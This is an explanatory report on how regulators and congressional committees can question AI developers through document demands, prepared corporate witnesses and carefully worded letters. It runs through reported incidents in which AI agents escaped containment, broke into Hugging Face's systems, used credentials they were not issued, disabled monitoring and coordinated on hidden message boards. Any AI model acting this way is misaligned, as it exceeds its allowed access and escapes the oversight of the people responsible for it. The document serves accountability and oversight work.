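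The likely reason for requesting marketing materials in an inquiry about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers is that the FTC's consumer protection authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs some connection between the incidents and the public. If a company advertised its models as secure while its engineers were watching them escape from tests, the advertising could supply that connection. The people who wrote the advertisements may have known nothing about the tests, which is one reason to question the company rather than its head of marketing.

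On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). As of early December, these demands were the latest publicly reported step.

OpenAI responded to the October document demands by promising to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic has stated its position mainly in the papers it filed for its stock market listing, where it told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also warned that its views on AI safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns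 of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm that warning. That reads a lot into them, since OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic and people at other companies also have to testify. But a company that believes it is a political target may answer every question as narrowly as it can, so investigators have a practical reason to explain why they want each item.

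The spokesperson's description suggests that the FTC addressed the testimony demands to individual executives. If so, it will learn what those people knew and decided. To get testimony that binds Anthropic, it would have to ask the company to designate a witness, which its rule also allows.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can investigate under their own consumer protection laws, and some had approached OpenAI before the FTC sent its demands. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reports that in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, a coalition of them asked the company for documents about its activities. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI and Altman. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later disclosed an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity risks,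 including the intrusion. The title of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that other states had already issued their own subpoenas.

Before a state is ready to ask questions, it can tell a company to keep the evidence. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that fifteen Republican attorneys general had done this in a letter to Altman. The letter covered all records of the Hugging Face breach, including an agent's notes to itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

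A preservation letter puts the company on notice that litigation may follow, which makes it much harder to excuse a later deletion as routine, but it doesn't get any questions answered. It costs almost nothing to send, so there is little reason to wait. Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence quickly. OpenAI's responders wiped the agents' first message board when they rebuilt Artifactory on 5 July, four weeks before the states' letter. At that point, nobody outside the company knew there was anything to preserve.

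Several states and the FTC may ask a company about the same events in different words. This burdens the company, and its lawyers will probably object. It also lets investigators compare sworn answers, if their confidentiality rules allow them to share what they receive.

### What companies object to

Companies object most often on grounds of relevance, burden and secrecy.

A company will find it difficult to defeat a demand by arguing that it is irrelevant. A court will enforce an FTC demand that is within the agency's authority, clear enough and reasonably relevant to the investigation. OpenAI might argue that an attack on another business's servers is not a consumer matter. That argument has some force if the FTC asks only about the attack, but less if the agency connects the attack to what OpenAI told its customers. When the FTC (2012) revised its rules, it cited case law under which courts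 judge relevance against the general purposes of an investigation, because the agency need not yet have a narrow theory of the case. A congressional committee needs a legislative purpose within its jurisdiction, which is usually easy to find when members are considering AI bills.

Arguments about burden are more serious, because an AI developer's logs can be enormous. The 2012 revision confirmed that FTC staff could inspect, copy or sample a company's records, partly to check that its search methods worked. The law firm Crowell & Moring objected that staff might use this power to search entire servers and email systems, and that the company would first have to check everything for privileged material. The FTC replied that it had modelled the provision on an existing civil procedure rule and intended it to supplement its other tools. For AI logs, sampling could reduce the burden, since investigators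 could check a few thousand runs before deciding whether they need the rest.

FTC staff often reduce the burden of a demand by agreeing to a shorter period, or to a search of only the employees with directly relevant experience. This is sensible in an ordinary case but risky when knowledge is scattered across the company. If the FTC had let OpenAI search only its incident response leaders' files for July 2026, the search would have missed the internal team that saw agents online in late May and the port sweep of 27 June. Investigators should agree to such limits only after they have seen the map of teams and dates, and should reserve in writing the right to demand the rest, as FTC staff already do when they accept a partial set of documents.

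Developers have real secrets to protect, but the FTC considers it improper for them to redact confidential business material from what they submit unless it is legally privileged. The agency has statutory procedures for handling what it receives, and a company can ask for extra precautions with the most dangerous technical details. Companies have more reason to worry about Congress, because a committee can decide to publish what it obtains. A committee that wants sensitive logs may get them sooner if it agrees to read them in a secure room.

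A company that objects to an FTC demand can gain about two months before the dispute reaches a court. It can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it, and the Commission generally rules within 40 days. The company must still comply with the parts it does not contest, and the Commission normally considers only objections that the company raised at its meeting with staff. For companies that do not petition, FTC staff said in 2018 that the default deadline was 30 days for the target of an investigation and 21 days for anyone else, though staff can extend it for a company that shows progress. The FTC cannot punish a refusal itself. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt.

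### Which power to use first

An inquiry should generally use demands on the company to establish what happened, and demands on individuals to establish who decided what.

This suggests sending the preservation letter on the first day, then putting written questions and document requests to the company, with a sworn certificate if the law provides for one. The inquiry then questions a witness designated by the company, who can explain the documents and be tested on them, and questions the chief executive last. An inquiry that starts with the chief executive is likely to collect sworn statements of ignorance and will have nothing to compare them with. A committee can follow much the same order with a document subpoena, a witness agreed with the company and then a public hearing.

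In an emergency where a dangerous model may still be running, a sworn answer in 30 days is too late. The inquiry should ask for a same-day briefing from whoever can see the company's live systems, treat the information as provisional, and still send the formal demand.

Members without subpoena power can ask the FTC or a state attorney general to include a particular question in the next demand. In their own letters, they can also ask the company to state which teams it consulted before replying. The company may ignore that request, but if it answers, a later investigator will know which teams it left out.

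## Make the company name and prepare a witness

Before 1970, a lawyer who wanted a company's testimony in a US federal lawsuit had to guess which officer knew the facts. The committee that drafts the federal civil rules wrote Rule 30(b)(6) to end the "bandying" that followed a wrong guess, in which one officer after another denied knowing the facts. Under the rule, the questioner names the company itself as the witness, and the company must choose people to speak for it and make sure they can answer.

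The committee also wanted to help companies. Lawyers who didn't know whom to question tended to question everybody, which tied up many officers.

### From the notice to the testimony

The questioner first sends the company a notice, or a subpoena if the company is not a party to the lawsuit. Either document must describe the topics "with reasonable particularity". A company could prepare a witness to testify about "each occasion since 1 January 2026 on which a model under test connected to a computer outside the company's network", because it would know which records to pull, but not about a topic as broad as "the safety of your models".

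The two sides must then confer in good faith about the topics. This duty has existed only since December 2020, when it was added in what The Florida Bar calls the first substantive amendment to the rule. The drafters' note, which the U.S. Court of International Trade reproduced when it adopted the same change, mentions overlong or ambiguous lists of topics and inadequately prepared witnesses. An earlier draft would also have required the parties to discuss who the witnesses would be. The committee dropped that requirement after a public consultation, which included a hearing in Phoenix transcribed in the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019). The company can therefore still send whomever it likes as its witness.

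The company next designates one or more witnesses and can divide the topics among them. They may be officers, directors, managing agents or anyone else who agrees to testify. A witness may know nothing about a topic when the company picks them. Questioning can normally last up to seven hours per witness.

The witness then has to learn the company's answers from its documents, its staff and, if necessary, its former staff. At the deposition, the witness must give information "known or reasonably available to the organization".

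In the invented case of the agent that logged in to a university's server, the company could designate its policy director. The director would have to ask the head of the testing team, who knew about the login, and then tell the questioner about it. If nobody had noticed the login, the outcome would depend on whether information in unread logs counts as "reasonably available". Searching one month's test logs for outside connections seems reasonable, while reading every log by hand does not. Courts have rarely had to decide how much searching is reasonable for records of AI agents, so an inquiry should agree with the company on what to search when they confer.

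### How much preparation is enough

*United States v. Taylor* (1996) is the usual starting point. The government was suing over the cost of cleaning up pesticide dumps in North Carolina, and wanted testimony from Union Carbide about events so old that the people involved might have left or died. The magistrate judge held that this did not excuse the company from preparing a witness from documents, past employees and other sources. He accepted that the work could be burdensome, but regarded it as an obligation that came with doing business as a corporation. Union Carbide could say it had no knowledge of a matter if that was true, but it could not then take a position at trial that it had declined to give at the deposition.

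Federal appeals courts have treated sending an uninformed witness as a failure to appear. In *Resolution Trust v. Southern Union* (1993), the federal agency that took over failed savings institutions designated two people who knew nothing about the matters in question, although its own documents identified a third person who did. The Fifth Circuit upheld an order that the agency pay the other side's costs, because sending such witnesses amounted to not appearing. The Third Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Black Horse Lane v. Dow* (2000), a dispute over contaminated land in which the landowner had sent an unprepared witness. Under this reasoning, a judge can penalise a company the first time it sends such a witness, without first having to order it to attend.

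*Brazos River v. GE Ionics* (2006), a water authority's suit over treatment equipment, deals with the opposite problem, in which a witness is told to testify only about what they saw. The Fifth Circuit held that a company should prepare its witness on facts within its collective knowledge, and that the witness should be allowed to testify about them. In *QBE v. Jorda* (2012), an insurer sued a contractor over water damage, and the insurer's witness could not answer questions on many of the listed topics. The magistrate judge set out 39 principles from earlier rulings and barred the insurer from offering evidence on those topics at trial. That penalty hurts a large company more than an order to pay legal costs, which it can easily afford.

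Most penalties are milder. In 2022 a federal court in Ohio sanctioned the electricity company FirstEnergy after its witness, an assistant controller designated to testify on 12 topics, said "I don't know" more than 100 times, according to Barclay Damon's *Federal Court Sanctions Party Where Corporate Representative Answered "I Don't Know" over 100 Times* (2022). The following year, the *Memorandum Decision and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah allowed up to 90 more minutes of questions for another unprepared witness and awarded no costs. A company that risks only another 90 minutes of questions may well decide not to prepare its witness thoroughly.

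### OpenAI's unprepared witness

The best-documented failure by an AI developer comes from the copyright cases that the New York Times, other news organisations and groups of authors have brought against OpenAI. One issue is "regurgitation", in which a chatbot reproduces text from its training data. OpenAI had an internal effort called Project Giraffe to limit this, and designated an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to testify about it and related topics.

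Monaco could say very little on OpenAI's behalf when he was questioned on 27 January 2026, although he had seemed a good choice of witness. He had written some of the project's code, and OpenAI had maintained that he knew more about the project than any of its engineers, according to a New York Daily News report quoted in *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for 'hazy recollections'* (Currier, 2026). At the start, Monaco asked whether this was the session that "refers to the corporate representative portion". He estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing for three topics. He had read some code, meeting notes, part of a colleague's testimony and a few other documents, and had spoken only to lawyers.

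Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, reviewed the transcript and video. She counted more than 40 uses of "don't know" by Monaco and at least 18 answers to the effect that he could not say "offhand". He could name only four people who had worked on the project, including himself, although he agreed there were many others and had just read the notes of their meetings. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times, and Wang found that Monaco's answers grew more evasive as the objections went on.

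In an exchange that could have come from any of the inquiries into AI developers, a lawyer asked Monaco how many times OpenAI had done something that is redacted in the public version of the order. Monaco did not know, even roughly. When asked who would know, he said, "I'm not sure if any single person knows how many." He added that the people who had done the work might remember their own parts of it.

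This was probably true, and it would have been a fair answer if Monaco had been speaking for himself. But it was inadequate as OpenAI's answer, because the company could have asked each of those people and added up the results. Sending an insider may have made the failure more likely. Someone unfamiliar with the project would have had to interview its staff, but Monaco could answer from memory until he was asked about something he didn't know.

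On 7 April, Wang ruled that the witness had not been properly prepared. OpenAI had already agreed to another three and a half hours of questions, which took place the next day. She put off any decision on sanctions, but warned that they might include a payment or a recommendation that the court treat certain answers as OpenAI's admissions.

The parties dispute what the second session revealed. In September 2024, OpenAI had told the court that it did "not currently have tools" to search its training data efficiently. In a heavily redacted motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that Monaco's new testimony contradicted this and two years of similar statements. They say OpenAI had built tools to search the training data for their content, and by June 2023 had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They call this deliberate obstruction. According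 to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case".

The plaintiffs' motion also describes a smaller episode that may owe more to confusion than to concealment. OpenAI had spent months resisting demands for the 78 million conversations. In May 2026, after the plaintiffs asked about a dataset with a different name, the company told them that this dataset was the 78 million conversations and had been available for their inspection since April 2025. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI either knew this all along or had not realised what it had already handed over. If it had not realised, its lawyers were fighting to withhold data that other people at the company had already released.

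### Better preparation at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic did more in a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics. Its main designated witness, co-founder Ben Mann, testified that he had spoken to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to learn what the company knew about the disputed topics, according to Anthropic's part of Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding Renewed Request for Deposition of Dario Amodei* (2025).

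The company used this to argue that Amodei need not testify. US courts often shield top executives from questioning unless they have unique first-hand knowledge that the other side cannot get less intrusively. Anthropic complained that the publishers had deliberately avoided asking Mann about the topics on which they now claimed to need Amodei. The publishers replied that depositions of other senior leaders had confirmed that Amodei knew things nobody else did. *Split decision* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the magistrate judge ordered him to testify for two and a half hours, potentially by video. Mann may have been well prepared, but his testimony did not replace that of the person who had made or joined in the decisions. An inquiry that wants to question the chief executive later should still put its questions to the company's witness first, so that the company cannot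 object that the witness was never asked.

Michael Clark, Meta's witness in a lawsuit brought by authors, had also talked to colleagues. In the published excerpts of Digital Evidence Group's *Video-Recorded 30(b)(6) Deposition of Michael Clark* (2025), he confirmed that Meta had not put LibGen, an online library of pirated books, on a list of sites that its data collection must avoid. He also passed on a colleague's explanation of why certain downloads would have been blocked anyway. But he would not say why LibGen was missing from the list, because Meta had drawn it up on lawyers' advice.

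Meta had a more mixed experience when state attorneys general questioned three of its designated witnesses in litigation over teenagers' use of social media. The states had asked for testimony on the "implementation and monitoring" of teen accounts, and complained that the witnesses could not give certain figures, such as the percentage of under-16s who had successfully changed their stated age to over 16. In its *Order Resolving Dispute Re: Meta Witnesses' Preparedness* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make Meta supply the figures, because the states had not listed them as sub-topics or raised them in negotiations.

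The states did better where a witness had said that she knew whom at Meta to ask. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to answer four direct questions in writing, including whether it uses contact details from disabled underage accounts to stop the same users from opening new ones. He also ordered the company to hand over a study that a witness had relied on. He rejected most of the open-ended questions as too burdensome so late in the case. The order suggests that when a witness says "I don't know", it is useful to ask who does and to get a promise on the record to find out.

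### Whether the company can change its answer

Courts often say that a designated witness's testimony binds the company, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

On the strict view, a company can't later contradict its witness's answer. Sidley's *Preparing Remote Deposition Defenses for Corporate Entities*, a guide by a law firm that represents companies, describes this as the minority position. A federal court in Washington came close to it in *Rainey v. American Forest & Paper Association* (1998). After its witnesses had testified, the association tried to use a former executive's statement that gave a different account. The court didn't allow this because the association had not shown that the information was unavailable earlier.

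Most courts treat the testimony as strong evidence but still let the company correct or explain it. Even in *Taylor*, which has a reputation for strictness, the judge wrote that a binding answer is not a formal admission that settles the issue for good. A jury can hear both versions and decide what to make of the change.

The two views also affect what happens after a witness says "I don't know". Wang explains that if the company prepared its witness properly, the court can hold the company to that answer. If it did not, the remedy is to prepare the witness and ask again. Being held to "I don't know" is a serious loss for a company that wants to argue the point at trial.

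An inquiry into an AI developer should prefer the looser view. Reviews of old logs keep turning up new incidents, and a company that is punished for every correction has a reason to stop looking, or at least to stop reporting what it finds. The inquiry should let an answer stand until the company corrects it, and require each correction to explain what the company found and why the first search missed it. A company whose witness prepared by reading for a few hours will find that explanation much harder to give than one that interviewed every team.

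### What the witness may refuse to answer

Attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts, but a designated witness often learns them from lawyers. Courts generally require the witness to give those facts anyway, since otherwise a company could keep any event secret by having its lawyers brief the witness. So OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, but its witness would have to say when the agents got out and which systems they reached.

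It is harder to find out why a company did something than what it did. Clark could say what was on Meta's list but not why, because lawyers had helped to write it. AI developers involve lawyers in many safety decisions, so a questioner who asks "Why did you restart the tests?" may be told that the reason was legal advice. It helps to ask for the surrounding facts, such as who made the decision and when, what they had been told about the incident, and what else they considered.

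A company can lose attorney-client privilege by using it selectively. OpenAI gave the plaintiffs an explanation for deleting training datasets made from pirated books, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. A court found that OpenAI had waived the privilege and ordered it to produce messages with its in-house lawyers about the deletion, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). At a hearing, OpenAI pressed the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*.

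Employees may have a separate reason to stay silent. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, but a company has no such right. The Supreme Court considered how these rules interact in *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The government had brought a civil case against Detroit Vital Foods' products and sent the company written questions, which a vice-president answered on its behalf. The government then prosecuted him and the president for selling misbranded goods, and both men argued that the government had forced them to incriminate themselves.

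The court upheld their convictions. The vice-president could have claimed his own privilege but had not. The company could not have used his privilege to avoid answering, and would have had to appoint somebody else who could give the information it had without fear of self-incrimination. The justices did not decide what should happen if no such person existed, though they suggested that a judge might postpone the civil questions until the criminal case was over.

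An AI developer can usually manage this. Suppose the engineer who switched off a safeguard fears prosecution. The company can send a colleague from another team to read the logs, tickets and change records and report what they contain. It may still be unable to learn what the engineer remembers but never wrote down. The questioner should therefore ask the witness which employees declined to talk during the preparation, since their refusals show where the company's answer is incomplete.

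### Objections to the rule

Companies complain that the rule turns testimony into a memory test. In the teen accounts case, Meta's lawyers argued that no witness could have anticipated and memorised the answers to such specific questions about data. They have a point, and the judge largely agreed, though mainly because the states' topics had been too broad. Questioners can ask for figures in writing, since a witness who has memorised them adds nothing, and use the oral session to ask what the figures mean. Kang had also directed the lawyers to supply their exhibits before the depositions, so that the witnesses would not be seeing them for the first time.

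Letting witnesses bring notes creates another problem, because a lawyer may write them. In a California property dispute, the defendants asked the Santa Barbara Superior Court to stop a company's witness from testifying from a "counsel-drafted script" and to strike the testimony already given from it. A list of dates and team names is harmless, but a page of finished answers is misleading because it sounds like the company's knowledge when the witness cannot explain it. The questioner can ask for a copy of whatever the witness reads from, then ask about something that isn't on the page.

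Preparation can also take a lot of work. Sidley gives the example of a question about what was discussed at a series of meetings, where a complete answer might require consulting every employee who attended over the years, including any who have left. An AI developer might similarly be asked about every informal message in which staff mentioned an agent behaving oddly. No sensible judge would require a complete answer to that. Summarizing a 2021 Ohio ruling, Sidley reports that the law requires a good-faith effort to collect the information, review documents and interview employees who know the facts, but not absolute perfection. OpenAI's few hours of reading were far less than could reasonably be expected, and the company then had to pay for a second session and a dispute over sanctions.

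When the list of topics is vague, the company does not know what to prepare, and the questioner cannot prove that the company failed to prepare. The states' experience with Meta shows that the questioner loses in this situation. The 2020 duty to confer was meant to help, but two sides that distrust each other can confer without agreeing on anything.

The strongest objection is that lawyers end up shaping the answers. They usually choose the witness, run the preparation and sit beside the witness during questioning. A careful lawyer can produce a witness who knows every fact but has learned to define "incident" so narrowly that few events count. The rule can't fully prevent this, but it lets the questioner ask how the witness prepared, which is what exposed Monaco. An inquiry should first ask whom the witness spoke to, what they read, how long the preparation took and which teams they left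 out. Lawyers can't easily script these answers, because the honest ones depend on what work the company did.

### A version for legislatures

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a legislature to copy Rule 30(b)(6). The closest precedents are the agency rules, and those agencies can go to court. A legislature could try to get a similar result through the wording of a subpoena, a rule of its own or a statute.

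The subpoena is the quickest. House rules let committees summon such witnesses as they consider necessary, and do not expressly limit this to human beings. A committee could address the subpoena to the company and attach something like this:

> The company shall name one or more people to testify on its behalf about the topics in this schedule, and shall prepare them to give all information known or reasonably available to it, including information from former staff and stored logs. Five days before the testimony, the company shall tell the committee whom each witness consulted and which record systems the company searched. If a witness cannot answer a question, the company shall answer it in writing within ten days.

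A company would probably agree to name a witness, because it gets to choose who testifies and may spare its chief executive. It is doubtful that the duty to prepare the witness could be enforced. The federal contempt statute punishes a person who fails to appear or who refuses to answer a pertinent question, and a witness who appears and says "I don't know" has done neither. Courts in civil cases treat that witness as absent under the civil rules, but a judge might hesitate to stretch a criminal statute in the same way.

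A House or committee rule would standardize the procedure. It could cap the number of topics, require staff to confer with the company, and give both parties' staff time to ask questions. Companies would know what to expect, and a new chair could not quietly drop the safeguards. But such a rule governs the committee's own conduct, so the company's obligation would still come from the subpoena.

Congress could create the missing duty by passing a statute that requires any company that receives a committee subpoena for testimony to designate and prepare a witness. The statute could treat sending an unprepared witness as non-compliance and let a federal court order a second session at the company's expense. The Senate already has a statute that allows it to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas in many cases, but the House has no equivalent. The president would have to sign the new bill, or both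 chambers would have to override a veto, so committees with inquiries already under way should not count on it.

A congressional committee cannot impose the most effective penalties, which require a judge. A court can stop a company from presenting evidence or treat a disputed fact as proved, and either may decide a lawsuit worth billions. A company testifying to Congress has no case to lose, so "binding" testimony means much less there. The company risks only embarrassment if it contradicts its testimony and prosecution if it deliberately lies. The committee can, however, publish a list of the questions the company failed to answer and subpoena the individuals who could have answered them. A developer might spend more than five hours preparing one witness to avoid having six engineers testify in public.

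The committee would also lack an impartial referee. Wang could watch the video and decide whether Monaco had been prepared, and neither side could accuse her of seeking votes. If a committee chair announces that a witness is unprepared, the company will call it politics and some committee members will agree, even if the chair is right. To reduce this problem, a chamber could ask a retired judge to review the transcript, or require the senior member of the other party to agree before the committee declares a witness unprepared.

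Congress has long maintained that, unlike a court, it need not honour attorney-client privilege, though committees often choose to. A chair could therefore press a witness like Clark for the reasons that Meta withheld in court. The right against self-incrimination does apply in Congress, but if an employee invokes it, the committee can sensibly follow *Kordel* and ask the company to send somebody else.

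A committee can get most of this before changing any rules if it negotiates for a prepared witness and for written answers to any questions the witness can't answer. It should ask the company to confirm the terms in a letter, so that sending a poorly prepared witness would clearly break the company's promise.

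## Write questions that every team has to answer

A company prepares its witness, or its written reply, for the questions it receives. If a committee asks about "security incidents", staff may search only the security team's tickets. Whoever drafts the question therefore has a lot of influence over how many teams the company consults.

Two senators each wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September 2026 about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, though neither letter was a subpoena. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked seven questions, with answers due on 24 September.

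### What the senators asked

Hawley wanted internal communications, technical details and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he also requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies in general. His main complaint was that the company had been "reckless" to go on testing after staff noticed that agents were misbehaving.

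Questions about reasoning are easy to answer badly, because a company can give whatever reasons it now prefers. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* suggests more pointed questions: why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, who authorised that, and who staff escalated the late-May sighting to. OpenAI could not answer the last two from a press release, because it would have to find a name or admit that it didn't have one.

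Senator Blumenthal wrote his letter after outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI agents that were using the site to communicate. He was also worried about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September and described as "less monitorable". The table sorts the letter's seven questions (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The last two columns are inferences about how a company like OpenAI could respond.

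| Question | Type | Who could answer truthfully alone | What that answer might leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All incidents in which agents escaped containment and took unauthorised action | List | Security, from its own tickets | Events that other teams filed as outages, research faults or "agent spam" |
| 2. All channels the agents used to coordinate, and how OpenAI missed the posts | List, explanation | Security | Channels that nobody has looked for |
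| 3. Whether and why OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could see | Yes or no, reasons | The staff who dealt with them | Records that the investigators did not know to request |
| 4. Steps taken to assess whether Astra's design will hamper oversight | Process | Research | Doubts among safety and security staff |
| 5. Why OpenAI released Astra despite knowing this | Justification | Policy or communications | Who objected, and what the decision-makers had read |
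| 6. When OpenAI learned that agents may have used other sites, and why it did not disclose this | Date, reasons | The leaders of incident response | Earlier sightings that never reached them |
| 7. When the board's safety committee heard of the breaches, and which of its recommendations the company rejected | Dates, list | The committee's secretary | Advice that nobody wrote down |

Letting one team answer the questions about the outside investigators and the board committee does little harm, because that team has most of the facts. The list of incidents, the list of channels and the date of first knowledge need company-wide answers, but the questions about them are loosely worded.

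Blumenthal asked for incidents in which agents both escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities. An agent that gets online because somebody misconfigured its test environment has arguably not escaped containment, so a careful lawyer could leave the incident out.

He also built disputed facts into his questions. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts on the German site, but four questions later he cited researchers who thought OpenAI had known about the site by June. The company could answer the earlier question by saying that it had noticed. He also wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data on a single week, whereas Representative Greg Casar had written a week earlier that they could investigate from 26 June to 13 July. A company can use its whole answer to correct such a mistake. He could have avoided the problem by asking, "Which dates did the data cover?"

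### How OpenAI responded

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Hawley and to another senator who wrote that week by saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley also invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline, but Altman declined, as Hawley told Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. No written answer to Hawley's or Blumenthal's questions appears to be public.

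OpenAI did reply to the House members who wrote in August, so their letter is a better test of what good wording achieves. The 23 questions published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) had 33 lettered sub-parts, and OpenAI had two weeks to answer but took three. Casar (2026) complained that the reply pointed to a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation and technical reports by two other companies. He listed nine matters the reply had left open.

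In the letter's best-drafted question, the members asked about internally deployed models that had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, for example by using credentials they were not issued or disabling monitoring. They asked the companies to mark each case as training, evaluation or internal use, and to say how many they had disclosed. According to Rep. Casar's office in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic did not answer the question and OpenAI gave no number. OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them.

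Careful drafting did not get an answer from either company, which is unsurprising because neither had to reply. But it made the gap obvious, since anyone can see that a number is missing, whereas a vague paragraph about safety culture may pass for an answer. Casar is a critic of both companies, but he published their replies alongside his own letters, so readers can check his list.

OpenAI's response also suggests that any future letter should ask a company that relies on a published document to quote the passage that answers the question and confirm that the passage is still complete. Otherwise, the company could cite a report that covers only June and July to answer a question about the past year.

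At the other extreme, a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing and listed no questions (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). That may be the quickest way to learn something, but it lets the company decide what the briefing covers.

### Define the words first

Questions should define "the company" to include its subsidiaries, its contractors and the outside firms that test its models. The House members cited two cases that show why. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Models that the evaluation firm Irregular was testing got online after being told they had no internet access. An OpenAI engineer who answered a question about "your tests" could honestly omit both cases. OpenAI can't speak for a government institute, but it can hand over what the institute told it.

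Questions should define "model" to include every checkpoint, copy and derivative, whatever it is called. Otherwise a company can overlook one that is still running, as OpenAI did for several days in July. The House members had to ask whether the Hugging Face intrusion involved two models or two versions of one, because press reports had left this unclear.

Even researchers disagree about what "deployment" includes, so an inquiry would do better to ask about "use", meaning any occasion on which the company runs a model. It can then have the company say whether each use was for training, testing or ordinary work.

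A definition of "incident" should describe an event without relying on anyone's opinion of it. For example, it could cover any time a model reached a system, used a password or changed a permission that its task did not allow. It should apply even if no harm followed and nobody opened a ticket. It would then include the posts that OpenAI calls agent spam and events that staff saw and thought harmless.

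The word "aware" causes the most trouble. OpenAI's agents left the first note on their internal message board on 12 May, and staff noticed the board at different times before the leaders of incident response heard of it. If a senator asks when OpenAI became aware of the board, the company could defend any of several dates, and the people drafting the reply will probably choose the one they know.

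An inquiry can ask for four dates instead of asking when the company "knew" about an event: when its systems first recorded the event, when a person first saw the record or an alert, when somebody understood what it meant, and when an executive heard about it. The gaps between the dates help investigators work out where a warning stopped.

It should ask for these dates team by team, using a list of teams attached to the letter. A team that knew nothing should answer "none" and name the person who checked. This is tedious for the company, but it means somebody has to ask the testing team, and somebody on that team has to answer.

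### Ask how the company reached its answer

The inquiry should ask the company for the name and role of each person it consulted, which record systems it searched, which dates the search covered and how it was done. In the invented case of the agent that logged in to a university's server, the uninformed policy director would have had to either admit to consulting nobody or start calling people.

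A list of what the company did *not* search is often more useful than a list of what it did search. It might include teams and former employees nobody contacted, logs the company has deleted and months the search didn't cover. The House members asked for something similar when they asked whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action and, if not, what prevented it from doing so. Casar also counted that among the unanswered questions. Companies will dislike producing such a list because plaintiffs' lawyers could use it against them, so an inquiry may have to promise confidentiality.

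Many letters from companies contain the phrase "to our knowledge". It is often honest, but the reader can't tell whether someone searched one inbox or the whole company. The inquiry should allow the phrase only where the company describes its search. Instead of "To our knowledge, no", the company would write "No, based on interviews with six teams and a search of outbound connections from March to June." Banning the phrase outright would push cautious staff either to claim more than they know or to say nothing.

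Answers also go out of date. OpenAI kept disclosing more incidents for two months after it first described the Hugging Face intrusion, so a truthful reply in July would have been badly incomplete by September. Casar asked OpenAI to release its future findings but set no date. It would be better to require a correction within a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, after anyone at the company learns that an answer is wrong. The company should also have to confirm on set dates that it has nothing to correct, because silence could otherwise mean that nobody has checked.

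### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's staff have been using an unreleased model since March, partly for coding and partly for hacking tests. A committee writes to ask, "Have you deployed any model that you have not disclosed?" The policy director could truthfully send any of these replies:

1. "Every model we have deployed has a published safety report." The director takes "deployed" to mean released to customers.
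2. "We announced in July that we were testing a more capable model." The public knows that a model exists, but not its name, what it can do or how long staff have been using it. OpenAI's early statements about the Hugging Face intrusion described its research model in much this way, as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. "The systems our staff use are versions of models we have already disclosed." A company decides for itself when a retrained copy deserves a new name.

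The director may think that each of these is a full answer, and could write all three without speaking to the testing team. A better version of the question would look like this:

> **Topic:** every model the company has used since 1 January 2026 without first disclosing it.
>
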